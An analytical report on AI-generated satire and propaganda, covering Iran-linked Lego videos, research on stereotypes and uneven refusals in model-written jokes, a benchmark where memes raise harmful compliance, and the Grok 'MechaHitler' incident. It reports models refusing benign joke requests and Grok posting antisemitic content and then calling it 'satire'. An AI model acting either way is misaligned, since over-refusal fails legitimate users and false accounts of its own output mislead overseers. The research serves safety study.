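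*Slopaganda* combines "propaganda" with "slop", a word for unwanted, mass-produced AI content. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *Slopagande*, credits the philosophers Michał Klincewicz and Mark Alfano and the researcher Amir Ebrahimi Fard with formalizing the term in March 2025. They used it for unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate political beliefs. A later investigation by the nonprofit Reset Tech found that the great majority of those who produce it have no political goal and just want revenue from clicks on divisive content. Explosive Media's videos are both slopaganda and ironic propaganda, but slopaganda doesn't have to be funny, and ironic propaganda doesn't have to be made with AI.

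The group had started in June 2025 with Persian-language videos in which human hosts discussed that month's war. Few people watched them. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), it switched to English and toy figures on March 7, 2026, and its audience grew quickly. The Canadian government estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide watched the videos in March, and that the true figure was probably about 200 million because platforms had removed many copies. But the report also refers to the 83 million as views. The number of people is uncertain because one person who watched five videos could count as five views.

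Russian and Iranian state media promoted the first video on X within 12 hours, but this promotion doesn't explain its later success, since only about 4 million of the 83 million views came from accounts located in Russia or Iran. The Canadian report cites researchers who attribute the videos' popularity to their humor and their appeal to people who don't usually follow war news. 404 Media (2026) adds that almost everyone recognizes Lego, while the White House's war memes often required familiarity with particular video games.

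Global Affairs Canada claims to have linked the operation directly to the Iranian state, but its more detailed finding is only that the group is "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's supreme leader on the country's top security council. The evidence is that a man who appeared in more than twenty of the group's Persian videos strongly resembles someone who worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential campaign. Instagram listed that team member as a collaborator on one of the Lego-style videos.

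The Canadian analysts also report that this man appeared on Jalili's Telegram account in June 2025, telling people to follow him at Explosive Media. But the posts they cite are from December 2024 and January 2025, before the group's channels opened, so either the dates or the citations must be wrong. The other evidence makes a connection to Jalili's circle plausible, but it doesn't show that the government ordered or paid for any particular video.

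The group has come closer to admitting a financial link. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), its representative, who calls himself "Mr. Explosive", told the BBC in April that the Iranian government was a "customer" but not an employer. In an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on November 30, he again described the group as independent. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a Persian-language report, adds that he named music sales and licensing as sources of income and claimed that a member of the US military donates part of a monthly salary.

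These statements don't necessarily conflict, since a private studio can sell work to a government. But "independent" would then mean only that the makers weren't on the state payroll. Their ability to publish also suggests a link to the state. Combs reports in *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* that 99% of Iran had been offline for more than a month, and quotes a monitoring group as saying that the authorities were giving selected users access in order to spread their narratives abroad. If the makers were posting from Tehran at the time, they probably had official permission.

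Other people were making similar videos, which makes it harder to tell who made each one. The Iranian news agency Tasnim shared one on March 10 with the watermark of a different, state-run institute. In July, NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) relayed a *New York Post* report that a nurse in Milwaukee was behind viral Lego-style videos praising Iran. The nurse had about 180,000 followers, and one of his videos showed an attempt to kill the American commentator Laura Loomer. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* credits Explosive Media with videos that threatened Loomer. The two reports may describe different videos, or one of them may misidentify the creator.

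The Canadian analysts also noticed a growing number of imitators, so a toy-brick style is poor evidence that a video comes from Tehran. A platform that removed every pro-Iranian cartoon on that basis would also silence Americans who oppose the war for their own reasons.

### Why YouTube acted on conduct

YouTube first suspended Explosive Media's channel on March 27 and had removed it again by April 10. A YouTube spokesperson said the channel had broken the rules on "spam, deceptive practices, and scams", according to The Jerusalem Post. The group instead wrote on X that YouTube had removed the channel for "violent content", and asked whether its toy animations were really violent. Both accounts could be accurate if YouTube cited different rules at different stages, but the company didn't say what the deceptive conduct was.

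YouTube also didn't explain why it relied on a conduct rule, but there are several likely reasons. Most content rules protect ridicule of a head of state, and a joke about Trump losing a war is ordinary political satire whoever tells it. But the group's videos also made false claims, such as that Iran had captured an American pilot, and an analyst interviewed by 404 Media described a "cartoonish antisemitism" in Iran's propaganda. To enforce content rules, YouTube would have had to separate the satire from the lies and the hate one video at a time.

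Rules on deceptive conduct apply to the whole channel and typically cover running fake accounts, inflating audience numbers or misleading people about who is behind a page. YouTube can enforce them without deciding whether a joke is funny, fair or sincere, and apply them equally to propaganda for Washington or Tehran. If a channel hides a government's role, viewers lose a reason to discount its message, even if they can see that the characters are plastic figures.

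The disadvantage is that nobody outside YouTube can check whether the channel really behaved deceptively or whether the company used a convenient rule to remove unwelcome satire. The group could present itself as a victim of censorship. Its videos also remained available elsewhere, and supporters could repost them from genuine accounts that broke no rule on deception. If a platform suspects that a channel has a hidden sponsor but can't prove it, the platform could label the channel and explain its evidence, which would leave the satire up and let viewers judge.

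### "The memes will continue"

A rule against hidden sponsors doesn't stop a government from posting propaganda under its own name. In January 2026, the US homeland security secretary's account posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney. The official White House account then posted a realistic altered version in which she was crying. After criticism, Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, wrote that the "memes will continue", and a colleague mocked the critics, according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

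The Trump administration had often posted AI-made images, but most were obviously cartoons or fantasies. One showed Trump in a fighter jet dumping excrement on protesters. Such pictures can be crude and insulting, but nobody would take them for news photographs. Elected politicians are entitled to ridicule their opponents, and private satirists use the same techniques against Trump.

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, defended the White House's approach. He argued that people who spend a lot of time online will instantly recognize the altered photograph as a meme. Their grandparents may not, he said, but they will ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looks real. He also considers a fierce reaction useful because it helps a post spread.

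Henry is right that memes have always had meanings that outsiders miss. But he concedes that some people will think the photograph is real, and he relies on their relatives to correct them. It's also unclear what the joke was. The "Two Buttons" meme exposed a contradiction, and the Lego-style videos exaggerated Trump's failures. The altered photograph only made a real person look more distressed than she did in the original.

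David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thinks calling the image a meme was an attempt to present it as a joke and shield the White House from criticism for manipulated media. He considers its purpose "much more ambiguous" than the earlier cartoons' purpose. Extremists seek the same deniability when they claim to be joking, although the image wasn't comparable to their hate speech. Calling a doctored image a meme would deserve as much suspicion if a Democratic administration did it, or an activist who had altered a photograph of a federal officer. The Associated Press notes that people across the political spectrum shared AI-edited images of the events in Minneapolis that month.

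Other researchers worry about the effect on public trust. Michael Spikes of Northwestern University argues that governments are responsible for providing accurate information, and that altered images from credible sources replace what happened with an idea of what happened. Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that such posts give other powerful people permission to share unlabeled AI content. These predictions are reasonable, but they come from comments on the news rather than experiments, so the size of any loss of trust is unknown.

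Even supporters don't always accept that a post is just a meme. On April 13, Trump posted an AI image of himself that resembled Jesus healing a man. Conservative Christians were among those who objected, and the post came down. According to Al Yafai, Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. Nobody mistook the image for a photograph of a real event, and its source was no secret. People were offended by its message, which neither an AI label nor a rule against hidden sponsors would have addressed.

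The arrest photograph is a better case for a label. If the EU's rule had applied, the White House would have had difficulty arguing that the picture was evidently satirical, because its realism made it misleading. A label saying that the picture had been altered would have corrected the false impression without stopping the White House from criticizing Levy Armstrong.

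## What do AI models produce when asked for jokes and satire?

In experiments, AI models often used stereotypes to complete jokes, and whether they refused a request depended heavily on who was joking about whom. Open models were also more likely to comply with a harmful request if it came with a meme. Most of this research tested models well behind the best available in late 2026, so it is a better guide to the kinds of failure to look for than to how common they are now.

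### Stereotypes in model-written jokes

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the jokes that score as funniest are also the most harmful. They took jokes from a Reddit forum, kept those that a classifier considered stereotypical, and removed the punchlines. They also discarded any setup that itself contained a stereotype, which left 10,000 that looked innocent. Six small and medium-sized open models then wrote five new punchlines for each setup, either just completing the joke or imitating one of 50 famous comedians, and produced about 15 million jokes in total.

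One model punned on two meanings of "bar", a standard and a pub counter, to suggest that Irish people drink too much. A classifier found stereotypes in about 55% of the ordinary completions and 59% of those in a comedian's style. These rates don't show how often the models would use stereotypes in everyday requests, because every setup came from a joke that originally contained a stereotype.

The researchers scored funniness in two ways, the first using a program trained on Reddit users' votes to predict which jokes people like. When they kept only the highest-scoring punchline for each setup, the most stereotypical jokes scored up to 7% higher on average than the least stereotypical ones. Toxic jokes also tended to score higher, by up to 20% for one model.

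The second was a large language model that rated each joke as hilarious, amusing or not funny. It rated 81% of the strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of jokes with no stereotype. Subtle stereotypes made almost no difference.

If a comedy app started with equal numbers of strongly stereotypical and stereotype-free jokes and published only those that this judge rates as hilarious, about 54% of the published jokes would be stereotypical. This small shift would happen without anyone asking for stereotypes, and it could grow if the developer trained the next model on the published jokes.

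Dogra and colleagues describe a bias amplification loop in which Reddit users vote for some jokes that rely on stereotypes, scoring programs learn that preference, and models optimized for high scores may then produce more such jokes. Their experiment found that the scorers tended to favor harmful jokes, but the researchers didn't retrain any models on the results, so they didn't observe the loop itself.

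The researchers also measured how predictable each punchline was. Language models write by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a punchline's "surprisal" is high when the model gave its words a low probability. Punchlines often work by surprising people, so a stereotype might be an easy way to get a laugh. Stereotypical punchlines were slightly more surprising than others for three of the models, but slightly less surprising for the three models in the OLMo family, which suggests that the OLMo models had learned stereotypes as a normal way to end a joke.

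Asking for inoffensive jokes helped only somewhat. When the researchers told two of the models not to be offensive, the share of stereotypical jokes fell from 61% to 52% for one and from 61% to 44% for the other. The share of toxic jokes fell by no more than two percentage points.

The main weakness of this part of the study is that software did all the scoring. The toxicity classifier flagged about 71% of the ordinary completions and the language model judge only 35%, so at least one of them misjudged many of the jokes. The judge also rated more than two-thirds of the stereotype-free jokes hilarious, which few human audiences would do. A judge trained on much the same text as the models that wrote the jokes may have the same biases about what is funny. If both associate drunk Irishmen with comedy, the judge will give jokes with that stereotype high scores whether or not people would laugh.

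### Satirical headlines

Dogra and colleagues partly addressed this by analyzing satirical headlines that people had rated for funniness. In an earlier project, three models had each turned serious headlines into satirical ones. A language model then checked both versions for stereotypes and toxicity.

| Model | Stereotypes in serious headlines | Stereotypes in satirical headlines | Toxic serious headlines | Toxic satirical headlines |
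|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 8.5% | 18.3% | 81.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.5% | 13.8% | 81.9% | 86.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 9.1% | 18.2% | 82.8% | 77.8% |

Stereotypes became more common in all three models' satire, but the toxicity results are hard to trust. The judge labeled more than 80% of the serious headlines toxic, so its labels may reflect unpleasant subjects such as crime and war.

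Headlines that people found funny contained stereotypes more often than the others did. For GPT-4, the rates were 20.5% for funny headlines and 9.1% for the rest. This is the study's best evidence that the link between humor and stereotypes isn't just a product of automated scoring. But the percentages appear to come from only 94 GPT-4 headlines, with stereotypes in 8 of the 39 funny ones and 5 of the other 55. A few different judgments could have removed the difference.

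### Who is joking about whom

The jokes in that study came from models that agreed to write them. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, examined when models refuse. They wrote 80 requests for jokes, each with blanks for who was telling the joke and who it was about. Half were openly malicious, such as a request to mock someone's appearance, and half were benign, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about someone's hairstyle.

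The researchers filled the blanks with pairs from 33 identities and then swapped the two identities in each pair. If a model refused to write a rich person's joke about a poor person but wrote the poor person's joke about a rich one, only the swap or chance could explain the difference. Five models responded to 48,400 of these requests and to 13,200 others that named a target but no speaker.

Kim and colleagues distinguished four kinds of refusal:

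- In a direct refusal, the model declines and offers nothing else.
- In a suggested alternative, it declines and proposes another approach, but doesn't write a joke.
- In an explicit alternative, it declines and writes a different joke.
- In an implicit alternative, it writes a joke that doesn't match the request, without saying that it has changed anything.

GPT-4o judged whether each model had refused. It agreed with a human annotator on about 97% of a sample of 1,540 responses.

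Models usually refused more often when the speaker belonged to the group with more money or social power. The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal rate was for each request than for the same request with the identities swapped.

| Request | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person jokes about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
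| Able-bodied person jokes about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person jokes about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight person jokes about a gay person | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Man jokes about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories, so they aren't representative of all 121 pairs in the study. But the pattern extended to less obvious cases. Averaged over the four models other than Grok, the refusal rate was 71% for an American's jokes about a Chinese person and 41% for the reverse. It was 52% for a software engineer's jokes about a janitor and 22% for the reverse.

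GPT-4o usually declined outright when it refused a White person's joke about a Black person, but it was more likely to write a substitute joke when it refused a Black person's joke about a White person.

Kim and colleagues argue that a model should refuse a malicious attack on someone's identity, whichever group it targets. In one of their examples, a model refused to write a White person's joke attacking an Asian person as stupid, then wrote the same attack with the races reversed. Both requests insult someone's intelligence and connect the insult to race. Some people would defend this pattern as a way to avoid punching down, since a joke about poverty sounds different coming from a millionaire, and Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can mean different things depending on who speaks to whom.

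Uneven refusal can harm both the groups that models will mock on request, which get less protection, and the groups they refuse to joke about, which may disappear from harmless comedy. It also stereotypes speakers by treating some as suspects and others as incapable of doing harm. The protection it offers is unreliable because the model usually can't check the speaker's identity.

Another part of the study suggests that models used identity as a shortcut. The researchers collected 400 jokes that didn't refer to any group and asked models what the teller of each one intended. Models labeled the intention malicious 51.5% of the time when a wealthy person told the jokes to a poor one, but only 31.2% when the roles were reversed. The models could answer that they were uncertain, but they rarely did.

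Some differences by speaker are reasonable. Models refused much less often when people joked about their own group than when the request named no speaker. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points for fat people joking about fat people and by about 34 for White people joking about White people. This leaves some room for self-mockery, which simple text filters often block.

### Refusals of harmless jokes

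Kim and colleagues' results also show that models refused some benign requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than when the roles were reversed. Only 40 of the requests were malicious, so at least 14 of the extra refusals must have been for benign requests. By the same reasoning, at least 11 of DeepSeek-Reasoner's extra refusals of jokes about physically disabled people were for benign requests.

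These figures are minimums, and the true numbers could be much higher. But a "refusal" in this study could also be a joke that didn't match the request, and people may disagree about which requests were benign. For example, a request for a harmless joke about a poor person's spending habits could easily lead to a cruel one.

None of these studies measured how often models refuse legitimate political satire, such as a sketch about a party leader's broken promises. Requests about identity are a poor substitute, since a politician's record is a fair target in a way that someone's race is not. A better test would use matching requests about politicians from different parties and include satire that quotes bigots to ridicule them. Human readers would also need to check the results, because a model can comply with a request for satire and still produce something too gentle to criticize anyone.

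### Harmful requests that come with a meme

People can also give a model a joke along with a request. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, built MemeSafetyBench to test how this affects vision-language models. It contains 50,430 pairs of real memes and written instructions. In 46,599 pairs, the instruction asks for something harmful, such as fake news or a scam email. The other 3,831 instructions are harmless.

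The researchers tested 14 open models and recorded how often each one refused, gave a harmful answer or completed the task. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail the task, for example by writing a scam email that makes no sense.

All 14 models refused harmful instructions less often, and gave harmful answers more often, when they received the meme as well as the text. Harmful answers rose from 31% to 75% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 2% to 9% for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

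Lee and colleagues tested whether memes led to more harmful answers than other pictures did. They gave five of the models 514 harmful instructions, with and without images. On average, 32% of the answers were harmful with no image, 48% with a picture of harmful text, 51% with an AI-generated picture, 54% with a picture that combined the two, and 59% with a meme. A plain picture of text therefore produced more than half of the increase seen with memes.

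The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4o had written each instruction to suit its meme, whereas the researchers chose the artificial images at random from the same broad category of harm. The memes may have had a larger effect because they were more relevant to the request. The study didn't include ordinary photographs either, so it can't show that humor was responsible. Other research has found that humorous wording can make some models refuse less often.

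When the models had to describe the meme first and received the harmful instruction in the next message, 13 of the 14 gave fewer harmful answers than when they received everything at once. All 14 still gave more harmful answers than with text alone. The difference between memes and the combined artificial pictures nearly disappeared, at 47.0% and 46.5%.

Larger models were also generally safer. In the InternVL2.5 family, the rate of harmful answers to instructions with memes fell from 45% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest. Adding the meme still more than doubled the largest model's rate, from 7% to 16%. Mid-sized models completed more harmful tasks than the smallest ones, which often failed to follow instructions, and the largest ones, which refused more often.

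In this test, no model refused more than 3% of the harmless instructions, with or without a meme. That is much better than the results for jokes about identity, but the models were different and the harmless instructions didn't test satire. Models that almost never refused sometimes did the work badly. One small Qwen model refused about 2% of the harmless requests with memes but completed only 31% of them.

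### AI-made antisemitism on social media

Tests like these don't show what people choose to publish. In *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, examines 307 posts that appeared on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between January 2025 and February 2026. It found candidate posts with keywords and AI detection tools, and trained analysts confirmed that each of the 307 was antisemitic and AI-generated. People made many of the videos with popular tools such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo.

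The posts received more than 30 million views. Some were openly violent, but many used humor. One recurring format imitated trailers for children's animated films to make light of the Holocaust. Another showed Jewish characters taking groceries or other property and claiming an ancient right to it. One Instagram account, which specialized in fake news broadcasts, produced less than 6% of the posts but received almost 19% of the views.

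Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts overall, and 87.3% of those that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews, by the time CyberWell checked. The posts that stayed up mostly relied on stereotypes, coded language or mockery, and some carried tags such as "#satire" or "#darkhumor". This fits the tests of automated filters on implicit hate, but it doesn't show that the tags protected the posts, because CyberWell didn't compare similar posts with and without them.

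Removal rates ranged from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X, with YouTube at 28.1%. The figure for X comes from only about 25 posts. CyberWell also reports hateful posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as an official partner, and its reports may have led to some of the removals.

The sample can't show how common such material is. CyberWell was looking for antisemitic posts, found them mostly in English, and left out anything that stayed inside an AI company's own app. One AI-generated song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv also made up a significant share of the posts. The sample contains only successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often the video tools refused. A separate test by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, gives some idea. Analysts gave 50 prompts to four video generators and got antisemitic or extremist videos in at least 40% of the tests, according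 to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*.

Some of CyberWell's examples also have more than one target. In one, a Facebook user posted a picture of Donald Trump with stereotypical Jewish features and joked that Venezuela's oil had been promised to him thousands of years ago. The joke criticizes Trump's military action in Venezuela by comparing him to a stereotype of greedy Jews. A model might allow the joke if it considered only the political satire, but it would block the criticism of Trump as well if it considered only the stereotype. A more useful response would make the point about oil without the stereotype.

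### Grok and the satire defense

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that a later Grok post described the name as "pure satire". IBTimes UK's *'Mechahitler Grok' Goes on Pro-Nazi Tirade* reports another post that dismissed the comments as an "epic sarcasm fail" meant to mock a troll.

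People who post propaganda use the same excuse, but it is even weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot. A language model asked to explain an earlier reply writes new text that sounds like an explanation but may have nothing to do with what produced the reply. The posts also lacked the usual signs of satire. They didn't exaggerate Nazi views to ridicule them, and the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, welcomed the posts.

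xAI itself didn't defend the posts as jokes. It apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts, and blamed an update that had accidentally restored some old instructions. The company said it had run experiments to find out which of them caused the problem. In the explanation that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok went along with hateful posts in a conversation when it should have refused to respond to them.

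The restored instructions also let Grok make jokes when appropriate, according to a copy of the statement in *groks instructies*. But xAI didn't list that line among the causes, so the incident isn't good evidence that permission to joke leads to hate speech. The instruction to match a post's tone is more likely to cause problems with humor, because a reply that matches the tone of a racist joke will probably be another racist joke.

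The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xai apologizes for groks extremist antisemitic posts* quotes xAI as saying that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model". But the model still wrote the posts, and better training might have made it refuse despite the instructions. NPR instead linked the behavior to an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the day of the incident. Musk partly blamed users, saying that Grok had been too willing to follow their prompts. Since xAI ran the experiments itself, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

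The accounts do agree that a few lines of instructions can matter a lot. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. A model that refuses hateful jokes in a laboratory test may therefore write them in a product with different instructions. Developers need to repeat those tests whenever they change a chatbot's instructions, even if the model stays the same.

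## How should a model answer a request for ironic propaganda?

A model should usually agree to write satire about powerful people and extremists. It should refuse jokes that would still spread hate or mislead voters if someone copied them without their context. Developers' published rules support most of this, but they contain little about satire, so a model has to work out many cases from rules written for other purposes.

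### What developers have written

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave, contains detailed rules on hate, extremism, political manipulation and creative work. OpenAI later added principles for users under 18 and published a broader update on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company organized the new version around values such as minimizing harm and supporting human agency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a good guide to OpenAI's position, though some of the examples may have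 changed.

OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec a level of authority. Users and outside developers can't override a "root" rule, but they can override a default by asking for something else. For example, models avoid abusing people by default, but should generally provide a roast if a user asks for one (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In one of the Spec's examples, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

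A root rule bans hateful content that targets people for traits such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It covers slurs, insults and demeaning language, but models may quote or discuss such material for critical, analytical or educational purposes. In OpenAI's examples, the rule protects majorities as well as minorities. A model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, and if a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, it should write the advertisement without the exclusion.

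Another root rule bans content that praises, endorses or helps extremist movements that promote violence. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State. The model should decline, but it can explain how such pamphlets work, describe warning signs of radicalization and suggest ways to counter the propaganda. Writing the pamphlet with a disclaimer is still a violation. A parody label would presumably be no better, because the user could delete it and have a working pamphlet.

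OpenAI also bans political content designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. A model can write a candidate a persuasive speech for a general audience. It shouldn't write a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities, or posts that use young Britons' money worries to turn them against the government. The rule applies whatever the topic or party. According to the 2025 Spec, OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibited political campaigning and producing political messages at scale.

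None of these rules has a satire exception like Meta's. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore allows for artistic contexts, but its rules on hate and extremism mention only purposes such as criticism, education, news reporting and historical analysis. Satire of a bigot could count as criticism, so the rules don't clearly forbid it. But a cautious model could refuse because the rules don't mention satire. OpenAI wants to avoid this kind of over-refusal elsewhere in the Spec, where it encourages models to take creative risks and to help with creative work without imposing a neutral viewpoint.

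The Spec's one example about satire concerns honesty. A user writing a satirical news article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics, and the model invents an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI reasons that this isn't lying, because the user doesn't expect the figure to be true. That is correct for the user, but someone who sees only a copied paragraph might believe the figure, because 2.3% is low but possible. An impossible figure, such as minus 40%, would be safer and probably funnier.

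Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using a creative project as a shield for a harmful request. It also suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response overall.

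Suppose 1,000 people ask for a monologue about a prime minister's broken promises, and 10 of them plan to use it in a dishonest campaign. Refusing would fail 990 people and barely hinder the other 10, who could write the jokes themselves. Now suppose 1,000 people ask for 50 memes that portray a minority as criminals. Most of them might only want a laugh, but the memes would demean the same people whoever posted them. Most users' lack of a political aim is therefore a much weaker reason to comply.

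Anthropic wants Claude to treat people across the political spectrum fairly, give balanced information on contested questions, and be able to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. In satire, this means Claude should be as willing to mock a left-wing leader as a right-wing one, and just as sharply. The jokes don't have to match, because the two leaders will have done different things.

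Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation. The *SpecEval* audit (2025) used AI models to write test prompts based on developers' published guidelines and to judge the responses. It covered 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The audit can't show how well current models follow rules that affect satire, because it tested behavior in general and developers have since replaced the models it covered.

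### Why models should be willing to write satire

Satire helps people criticize those with power over them, and a model that refuses to write it mostly fails people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. A model can also fail a satirist by writing something so mild that it doesn't criticize anyone.

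A defender of stricter models could reply that people wrote satire long before AI and still can. A model that declines to draft a cartoon deprives the artist only of an assistant, while a platform that removes a published cartoon takes away the artist's audience. This reply is more convincing for a professional comedian than for someone who can't write fluently in the language of the debate, or who has a good idea for a sketch but no experience of writing one.

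The reply also weakens as more people write with AI. If a few companies' models all avoid the same subject, they could affect what millions of people publish. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warns against avoiding topics in a way that, at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life".

Unequal refusals are another reason to be permissive. Kim and colleagues found that several models were much more likely to refuse a joke when the speaker belonged to the group with more money or power. This protects groups unevenly and gives users reason to suspect political bias even when a model refuses for a good reason.

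However, a developer could also make refusals equal by having its model refuse every joke about identity. Unequal refusals are therefore a reason for consistency, and a reason to be more permissive only if some of the refused jokes are worth writing. Many are, including self-deprecating ones. Some critics would argue that equal treatment is the wrong aim, because an insult can do more harm to a group that already faces discrimination or violence. That is a good reason to take particular care with jokes about those groups, but it doesn't justify writing cruel jokes about everyone else.

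### Why models should sometimes hold back

The main argument for restraint is that AI makes propaganda cheap to produce. The Daily Stormer offered to pay its writers by the article, while a model can draft hundreds of captions in minutes at little cost. A propagandist needs only a few of them to succeed. If one meme in 500 spreads widely, a batch of 5,000 should produce about ten successes.

Producing propaganda is often easier than finding an audience for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote a self-described expert community based in Israel. They built a website with copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good, but they appear to have reached relatively small audiences. A determined propagandist who is refused can switch to an open model with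 weaker safeguards, so refusals mainly stop people who won't switch.

Cheap production can matter even if one campaign drew a small audience. Explosive Media's earlier videos also attracted few viewers, but its AI-made cartoons about the war with Iran drew tens of millions of views within a month. A propagandist who can try several styles cheaply is more likely to find one that works. Refusals can still be useful even if they don't stop the most determined people, because many users who ask for a hateful meme on impulse will give up.

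Another reason for restraint is that a model can't keep a joke in its original context. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or how someone will use its answer later. A user can honestly want a sketch for a comedy night and then post one paragraph of it, and a stranger can copy that paragraph without the title.

This argument applies to almost all satire, so a model that refused everything a stranger might misread would have to refuse most parody. Defoe's readers misunderstood him with the whole pamphlet in front of them, and people have mistaken articles in The Onion for news. It makes more sense for the model to consider what might happen if someone took the piece literally. A realistic recruiting pamphlet might lead that reader to join the group, which is more serious than thinking less of a president because of an exaggerated monologue.

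Humor makes messages only slightly more persuasive on average, which also weakens the case for broad refusal. But some harms don't depend on persuasion. A false voting date can make someone miss an election without changing their politics, and a joke can demean people even if it changes nobody's mind.

### Five questions to ask about a request

The case for permissiveness is strongest when the joke targets a powerful person or an institution, and the case for restraint is strongest when the material would work as propaganda without its comic setting. Five questions can help a model tell these situations apart, though they are not an established standard.

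1. Who is the joke mocking?
2. What claim remains when you remove the joke?
3. Would people still recognize a copy as satire?
4. Does it state checkable falsehoods about real people or voting?
5. Does the user want it for mass or targeted distribution?

A joke can target someone other than the person it mentions most. A sketch full of a bigot's opinions about immigrants may be mocking the bigot. A joke may also have two targets, as did the deepfake that ridiculed a Scottish councillor by portraying refugees as rapists. If asked for something like that, a model should look for a version that keeps the criticism of the councillor and drops the attack on refugees.

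The model can restate a joke as a plain sentence to find the claim it makes. A joke about a minister who needs a map to find parliament becomes "this minister is rarely at work." A joke about an ethnic group may become "these people are thieves." The minister can dispute the first claim with an attendance record, and voters can judge the minister. The claim about the ethnic group condemns people for belonging to it, even when it is made as a joke.

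A model that used only this question would misclassify "A Modest Proposal" as a call for mass murder, because without the irony, Swift's pamphlet recommends killing poor children for meat.

A model has to consider the claim and the target together. In Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the remaining claim may be that landlords and English policy are destroying the Irish poor, but a model can reach that claim only by first working out whom Swift is mocking. Once it recognizes that the target is the heartless planner and the people who think like him, it can read the pamphlet as an attack on cruelty to the poor. The pamphlet also does well on the question about copies, because few readers take it literally.

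To judge how copies might be read, the model should imagine a screenshot without the user's explanation, the title or a parody label. If the satire depends on a label, the model can often put the exaggeration into the sentences themselves. This can weaken the writing, since some of the best parody is subtle. Subtlety is worth keeping when a misunderstanding would only embarrass someone, but not when the copy would help a violent group recruit.

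Satire is full of false statements, so falsehood alone is no reason to refuse. The danger comes from false claims that people could believe and act on, such as an invented conviction or a false report that a polling station has closed. People are unlikely to act on a claim that a senator has sold the moon, but a realistic claim that the senator sold a vote to a named company could damage both the senator and the company, even if the user finds it funny.

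The last question is what the user plans to do. A request for one sketch is different from a request for 300 versions, each written to exploit the fears of a particular age group. A large number alone is not suspicious, because a comedy writer may ask for 30 punchlines and keep two. A model should be more concerned about finished posts for many accounts, or jokes that depend on manipulating a particular audience.

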